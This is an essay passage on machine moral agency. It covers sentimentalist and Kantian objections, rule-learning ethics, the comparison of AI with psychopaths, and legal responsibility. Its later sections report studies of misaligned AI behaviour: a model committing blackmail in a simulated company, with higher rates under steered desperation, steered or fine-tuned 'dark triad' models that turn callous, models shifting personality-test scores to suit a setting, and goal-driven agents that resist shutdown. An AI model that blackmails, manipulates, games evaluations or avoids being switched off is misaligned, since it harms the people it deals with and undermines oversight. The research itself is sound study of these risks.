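Semler therefore ends by shifting the burden of proof to defenders of Véliz's view, who must explain why it is not enough to know that pain is bad, and why having felt pain would help an agent understand the rest of morality. Véliz could respond to the first question by asking why such knowledge would be enough. The second is more difficult for her, because feeling pain does not teach anyone why it is wrong to read other people's letters.

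### Wanting others to be well off

The robot must also have a motive to act, and Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone cannot provide one. Semler can accept Hume's point, because many modern Humeans define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not anyone feels it. A father absorbed in his tax return still wants his children to be safe. Similarly, a robot could want other people to be well off. Semler adds that it might have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

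This is a good answer to the claim that nothing could move the robot, but it does not show that the robot would want anything good. Véliz cites philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A robot with no selfish desires might still care only about winning at chess.

Semler also disputes the view, which some philosophers infer from psychopaths, that moral agency requires affective empathy, which machines without feelings would lack. Psychopaths may understand morality but choose to ignore it, or have too little motivation to follow it. In either case they would be moral agents, though bad ones, and calling a machine a psychopath would imply that it was a moral agent too. If psychopaths are not moral agents, the reason may be that they govern their own behaviour badly, rather than that they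 lack empathy.

Semler would also hold the robot responsible, provided it could explain why its action was wrong and recognise that it owed the victim compensation. Véliz thinks that punishing a robot would be only for show, and fears that if we blame machines, the people who designed and used them will escape blame. Semler accepts that some forms of praise would be pointless, and that the robot would not count as responsible under theories that base responsibility on emotion.

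*Moral Agents Unlike Us* (Semler, 2025) adds that even genuine moral agents should not always replace human ones if they lack consciousness. Such agents feel no emotions, and nobody owes them moral consideration for their own sake, which Semler thinks matters in relationships and for some kinds of responsibility. A patient could therefore have good reason to want a human doctor to make a decision, even if a machine would decide equally well.

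### Kantians against the machine

Erica Neely sides with Semler, as a rationalist might be expected to. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), she says she thinks Kantian ethics suits AI particularly well because it depends only on rationality.

Dieter Schönecker disagrees, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He accepts that a computer might be able to run Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a given principle, but he denies that it could have practical reason, the power to recognise what is good and to will it. His quick argument is that Kant thought practical reason must be free, whereas the laws of physics determine what a computer does. His other, less familiar argument depends on feeling.

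In Kant's view, God always wills what is right and so never experiences the moral law as a command. Human beings do, because they have desires that conflict with it. On Schönecker's reading, we know through reason what we ought to do, but only the feeling of respect lets us recognise that we are bound to do it. This does not make Kant a sentimentalist, because the law would be valid even if nobody felt anything. But it does imply that a computer that felt nothing could never recognise an obligation, so it could act in accordance with duty but never from duty.

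Schönecker uses the thought experiment about Mary, who knows every physical fact about color but has never seen any, to argue that computers feel nothing. Mary learns something when she first sees red, so a complete physical description leaves out what experience is like. Schönecker says we can know everything about how a computer works, and there is still nothing it is like to be one. But the argument about Mary cannot establish that computers lack feelings, because a complete physical description of a human brain would also leave out the feelings that humans have.

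Another problem is that Kant's God has a perfectly good will but feels no respect for the moral law, so feeling cannot be necessary for every moral being. Schönecker replies that God has a will and computers do not, because their states are not about anything. He concedes that it is not easy to say how a being could act for the sake of the law without moral feelings. His reply also makes the argument depend on whether a computer's states are about anything rather than on whether it has emotions.

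On the more usual reading of Kant, reason recognises both the moral law and its authority over us, and respect follows when this recognition humbles our self-love. A machine that felt nothing could still recognise the law. It would not feel humbled, but if it had no self-love, there would be nothing to humble. This reading fits better with Kant's claim that the law holds for all rational beings, and it removes Schönecker's obstacle, though it does not show that a machine could be free.

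In another chapter of Kim and Schönecker's collection, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker reject the objection that robots cannot be moral agents because they lack emotions. They argue that responsibility depends on the ability to deliberate, because psychopaths may be responsible for what they do despite their abnormal emotions, while babies have normal emotions and are not responsible. They still conclude that no robot could meet Kant's standard. A Kantian agent must make the moral law binding on itself, and any law a robot followed, even one learned from experience, would ultimately come from what Kant called "an alien hand".

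A robot's rules can conflict, as when a self-driving car must choose between protecting life and keeping its passengers comfortable. Benossi and Bernecker think this makes a robot more like a human being than like God, and that it would therefore need some equivalent of the feelings through which the moral law affects us, which for Kant included conscience and self-respect. But their main objection is about autonomy, and it doesn't support the comparison with psychopaths because it would apply just as much to a robot that felt remorse.

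### Rules instead of emotions

Susan and Michael Anderson, who also contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, think that ethical machines are better off without emotions. People often behave badly because they get carried away by their emotions, and they have evolved to favour themselves and their own group. A machine need not have these faults. It must be able to recognise what people feel, but the Andersons think it wrong to make a robot that tricks children or frail old people into believing it has feelings for them.

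The Andersons start from cases in which ethicists agree about the right answer, and have a machine learn from them a general principle for weighing duties against each other. Suppose an elderly man asks his care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The robot must respect his wishes, but it must also protect him from harm, and his doctor may have asked it to call if he starts drinking heavily. The Andersons say the principle should ideally work in situations the designers did not foresee. Where ethicists disagree about what is right, they would not let the machine act alone. They do not regard such machines as full moral agents, and are glad of this because it means the designers are to blame for any harm.

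Véliz objects that morality cannot be written down as rules. A programmer who wants a machine not to cause suffering might tell it never to make anyone cry, but that rule would stop it from vaccinating a child who cries at the needle. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine will still be following a substitute for morality and will go wrong in the next case nobody foresaw. Barbosa and Costa recall a scene in the film *I, Robot* in which a robot can save only one of two people from drowning. It rescues a policeman instead of a twelve-year-old girl because it calculates that he is more likely to survive. A programmer could easily give children extra weight, but would then have to decide how much.

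Kant noticed a related difficulty. Someone with a rule still has to judge whether it applies to the case in front of him. If he needs a second rule to decide that, he will need a third to apply the second, and so on without end, so at some point he must simply judge. Schönecker declines to defend the conclusion that computers, which have only rules, can never do this, because what we call judgement may be a quick and unconscious weighing of considerations that itself follows rules.

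Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that robots cannot replicate moral judgement because nobody can reduce it to rules. Semler answers that this is a problem about how people program machines, not about consciousness. A machine without feelings could deliberate case by case, as people do. Adam Poulsen, whose reply the Andersons contributed to, points out that many researchers already prefer to have machines learn from examples rather than follow a moral theory. Language models also learn from examples, so Véliz's objection to lists of exceptions applies less directly to them, although they may still learn the wrong lesson.

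Learning from examples has a drawback that would bother the Andersons. They want a machine to be able to produce the principle behind its decision, so that people can inspect that principle and trace it back to the cases it came from. If no such principle exists, or it lies somewhere among billions of numbers, people will have to judge the machine mainly by what it does. But explicit rules are not automatically safer. Alan Winfield, another contributor, reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than one line of its code.

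## How far the comparison between AI and psychopaths holds

Alan Winfield's robot presumably felt nothing before or after the change to its code, so a lack of feeling cannot explain why it turned aggressive. Journalists still call AI psychopathic. The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi collected headlines such as "All AIs are psychopaths" and asked what the comparison would mean if taken seriously.

She finds psychopaths and AI agents alike in two ways. Both lack moral emotions, and both are instrumentally rational, meaning they can find effective means to their ends. To illustrate the first, she quotes Jack Abbott, a convict with a diagnosis of psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model also learns about emotions only through words. But psychopaths and AI systems lack moral emotions for different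 reasons. A psychopath is sentient and could in principle feel remorse but does not, whereas an AI system, as far as anyone can show, is not sentient.

### Why the comparison is with subclinical psychopaths

The second likeness does not fit the burglar who lay down to rest in his victim's house. Nerantzi therefore compares AI with "subclinical" psychopaths. Researchers often divide the PCL-R's items into two groups, one for social and emotional detachment and one for antisocial behaviour. Subclinical psychopaths score as high as other psychopaths on detachment but only slightly above normal on antisocial behaviour. They are callous and manipulative, but they control themselves well enough to plan ahead, and some have successful careers in finance.

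Nerantzi likens psychopaths to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic theory. She sees the same pattern in the "rational agent" of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which chooses the action it expects will best achieve its goal. Such an agent might blackmail an opponent to win at chess, or manipulate a market to make a profit.

One of Nerantzi's own examples complicates this picture. Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery. He took foolish risks and could not even choose a time for a doctor's appointment, so losing emotion did not make him a cool strategist. If subclinical psychopaths plan well, they may do so because they still have some emotion, as Larsen's account of psychopathy would suggest. A machine can rank its options without emotion because its designers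 can give it a score to maximise.

The table compares subclinical psychopaths with current language models.

| Property | Subclinical psychopaths | Current language models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Yes | Not enough evidence |
| Affective empathy | Weak | None, if they feel nothing |
| Cognitive empathy | Largely intact | Often good at recognising emotions in text |
| Self-interest | Strong | Depends on training and instructions |
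| Impulsiveness | Low for a psychopath | No clear counterpart |
| Imitating emotion | Skilled | Skilled |
| Origin of goals | Their own desires, which they can reconsider | Training and users' instructions |

AI and psychopaths are most alike in their ability to read and imitate emotions. These skills make manipulation easier, but good nurses have them too. The skills are frightening in a psychopath because he uses them for his own benefit.

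### Why a lack of emotion does not make a machine selfish

Nerantzi describes both psychopaths and AI agents as "rational calculators of their own interest". A psychopath has interests of his own, such as money and status, but an AI agent of the kind she describes has a goal that somebody assigned to it, and she accepts that it may be unable to choose or reassess that goal. Suppose a clinic sets a scheduling program to maximise the number of patients its doctors see. The program gains nothing by succeeding. It might still do harm by cutting every appointment to three minutes, because nobody specified that patients need time to explain what is wrong.

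The program could also look selfish, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. But the program would do these things for the sake of its goal, and a different goal might give it reason to hand the resources over.

Language models fit the picture of a goal-maximising agent less well. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain that developers first train a model to predict text, most of which people wrote, and then train it to answer as a particular character. Anthropic, where they work, trains its models to answer as Claude, a character meant to be helpful, harmless and honest. *Limitations of Computational Morality* describes how Anthropic has used feedback based on written principles, partly to discourage psychopathic or power-seeking answers.

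None of this guarantees good behaviour. Human writing depicts dishonest people as well as caring ones, and training towards honesty can fail. A company can also deploy a well-trained model as an agent and tell it to raise profits, which brings it closer to the agent Nerantzi has in mind. But whether the model then behaves selfishly depends on its training and instructions, and we cannot infer it from the model's lack of emotion.

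### Moral judgements and personality tests

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested something close to the moral/conventional distinction in 14 models. They first used 73 pairs of moral phrases to locate the parts of each model that changed its moral answers. They then wrote new pairs of short phrases that differed in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs concerned morality, and others concerned etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. The located parts contributed about as much to the model's judgments of bad manners or risky shortcuts as to its judgments of moral wrongs. Removing them weakened the model's preference for the better option by a fifth to a quarter in both moral and non-moral cases.

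The models could still distinguish the standards. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, each model favoured the same standard as human raters 81 to 92% of the time.

Sackris thinks that people use one general capacity to judge both cruelty and rudeness. If so, a system that judges both with the same machinery resembles people in this respect, though a sentimentalist might see something psychopathic in it. Liga and colleagues did not ask whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, which was the central question in Blair's experiment with prisoners. They did find that the models often treated harm to other people as worse than the same harm to oneself, which counts mildly against the comparison with psychopaths.

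Right answers are weak evidence of moral competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, complain that researchers mostly check whether a model's verdicts match those of human beings. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) describes an experiment that used explanations instead. People read accounts of why acts were or were not wrong, and tried to tell which were written by GPT-4 and which by university students. That is a harder test, but a model trained on millions of such explanations could do well without caring about any of them, as could Cleckley's psychopath, who repeats the right words.

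Other researchers have given models personality tests. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) mentions a 2024 study in which GPT models scored above the human average for narcissism and for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others strategically. Psychologists group these two traits with psychopathy as the "Dark Triad".

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, about a thousand everyday situations for each of three traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Psychopathy scores were the lowest, with a median near zero. But the scores changed with the setting. Every model's psychopathy score fell when the researchers told the models they were applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre. When the researchers told them to appear ruthless for a leadership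 job, most scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points, and several models' psychopathy scores also rose sharply.

A low score therefore shows how a model answers in one setting but reveals little about what it would do in another. Psychologists have the same problem with people, which is one reason PCL-R raters also read case files. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be a long record of what it did on real tasks.

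### Making a model callous

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, identified patterns of internal activity in Llama 3.3 that were stronger when it answered as a manipulative person than when it answered as a kind one, and amplified three of them. On a five-point scale, the model's callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its cognitive empathy fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. The model also became much more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage.

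This resembles the human pattern of understanding other people's feelings without caring about them. The likeness is incomplete, because psychopaths are notorious for lying, but the altered model was no more willing than before to hide a defect from a car buyer. Berg and Lulla also tested only one model, with five runs in each condition, and relied on its answers to questionnaires and imaginary situations.

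Even so, the experiment is a problem for the view that a lack of feeling makes machines psychopathic. If Llama felt nothing, that was true both before and after the change, yet only the altered version had something like a psychopath's profile. In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) produced similar changes by training models on as few as 36 questionnaire items. They also surveyed 318 people and found that the empathy problem connecting the three dark traits was a tendency to enjoy other people's suffering. A machine without feelings could not enjoy anyone's suffering, even if it acted cruelly.

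### Emotion-like states in Claude

Nerantzi calls it uncontroversial that AI agents lack moral emotions, but experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues complicate this claim. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, and found a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. The patterns also appeared outside the stories. For example, the guilt pattern became active when a user said he had forgotten his mother's birthday, without using the word "guilt".

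The patterns affected what the model did. Strengthening the one for bliss while the model considered an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and strengthening the one for hostility made it less likely. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a test in which the model could commit blackmail in a simulated company. It normally did so 22% of the time. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation and suppressed the one for calm, the rate rose to 72%, and when they did the reverse, it fell to zero.

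Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say that such states do not imply subjective experience. A model that had learned from novels how desperate people behave could act the same way without feeling desperate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) interprets the evidence as being about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the states even count as functional emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that the patterns in Claude only affect what the model writes, as any other feature of the conversation might. They also object that each emotion has a consistent pattern in Claude, whereas in people the same emotion can produce different brain activity on different occasions. This objection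 is weaker, because they also say that an emotion need not take any specific physical form. They would credit a language model with emotions if its states reorganised its processing in a sustained way, even without a body or conscious feelings.

Claude blackmailed people more often when something like desperation was strong, and never when the researchers made it calmer. This does not fit the psychopath's reputation for harming people calmly. But neither desperation nor calm is a moral emotion, so we cannot tell from these results whether something like guilt or compassion would have restrained the model.

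### Anger as a judgement

People who claim that machines have no emotions usually assume that emotions require feelings. In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) rejects this assumption for some emotions, with anger as his main example. Suppose a woman is furious that a colleague betrayed her. She meditates until her heart slows and the feeling fades, but she still judges that he wronged her and may act on that judgement later. Vaidya says that she is still angry. If so, anger requires the judgement but not the feeling or the bodily changes.

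Vaidya considers the objection that the woman's anger has changed into a different emotion, and answers that we would then have to count a new kind of anger for every drop in her heart rate. A simpler objection is that she is no longer angry and only remembers, correctly, that she was wronged. Vaidya replies that anger without any feeling is a natural consequence of his view. That may be so, but someone who does not already hold his view could take this consequence as a reason to reject it.

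Vaidya's argument is about what machines with general intelligence could be like, not about language models in particular. He thinks such machines could make the right kind of judgements and use them in reasoning and action, whether or not they had any experiences. But he concedes that sympathy, empathy and compassion are essentially feelings, so a machine without experiences could at best be indignant on a victim's behalf without having any compassion for her.

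Indignation might be enough for Prinz, who thinks that morality depends more on anger and guilt than on empathy. But Prinz wants emotion to explain moral judgement. If anger consists of the judgement that somebody did wrong, then the claim that moral judgement requires anger means only that it requires a judgement, and a rationalist could agree with that.

### Who should answer for harm

Courts punish psychopaths. The insanity defence typically covers people who are out of touch with reality, for example because of hallucinations, but psychopaths know what they are doing. Most writers on AI, however, deny that a machine could be morally or criminally responsible. Nerantzi asks whether we can consistently hold both positions.

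She calls the first way of being consistent the denial thesis. On this view, blame is fair only if a person can respond to moral reasons, which takes emotion as well as intelligence. It follows that neither psychopaths nor AI agents are responsible, and that the law should extend the insanity defence to psychopaths.

The acceptance thesis holds that a general ability to reason is enough to make someone open to blame. In support, Nerantzi cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's argument that someone who cannot see why injuring you counts against an act still judges that it doesn't, and that we can blame him for that judgment. Few people defend the acceptance thesis for AI. Those who do often compare AI agents to corporations, which some legal systems punish even though corporations have no feelings.

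Anyone who excuses machines only because they lack moral emotions should therefore also excuse psychopaths who lack them. But Nerantzi accepts that machines differ from psychopaths in other ways, such as being unable to suffer. A judge could consistently send a psychopath to prison and refuse to try a robot, as long as the robot's lack of moral emotions was not her reason for refusing.

Nerantzi suggests that even the argument from suffering might help psychopaths, since they seem to tolerate pain well. This objection seems weak, because someone who hardly minds physical pain may still hate the thought of ten years in prison.

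The denial thesis also needs evidence that psychopaths cannot respond to moral reasons. Nerantzi relies partly on Blair's early experiments, which she takes to show that psychopaths treat every wrong as merely conventional. Some prisoners' answers support her reading, since they said only that hitting a child was not "socially acceptable", but Blair's main result in 1995 was that psychopaths treated conventional wrongs as moral ones. *Narrative approaches to the morality of persons with antisocial personalities* (2025) reports that many writers now think laboratory research leaves the question of responsibility open. Someone could therefore accept the principle behind the denial thesis and still think the courts are right to punish most psychopaths.

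Nerantzi traces the disagreement to different ideas of what criminal law is for. Supporters of the denial thesis want convictions to reflect accurately whether someone deserves blame. Supporters of the acceptance thesis want the law to help people live together, and think a responsible person is whoever the community treats as one. This is close to Coeckelbergh's view that appearances are enough.

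The second approach would let public opinion decide when machines become responsible, but it may not be a good guide. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies, with 3,895 participants, in which people tended to infer from a machine's intelligence that it was also morally competent and motivated. A community that made this mistake might hold a machine responsible mainly because it was intelligent.

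Punishing the machine might still change its behaviour. Nerantzi suggests that economic motives could replace the fear of suffering. A trading program would avoid manipulating the market if its designers made it count expected fines as losses, but this would work whether or not anyone thought the program deserved blame.
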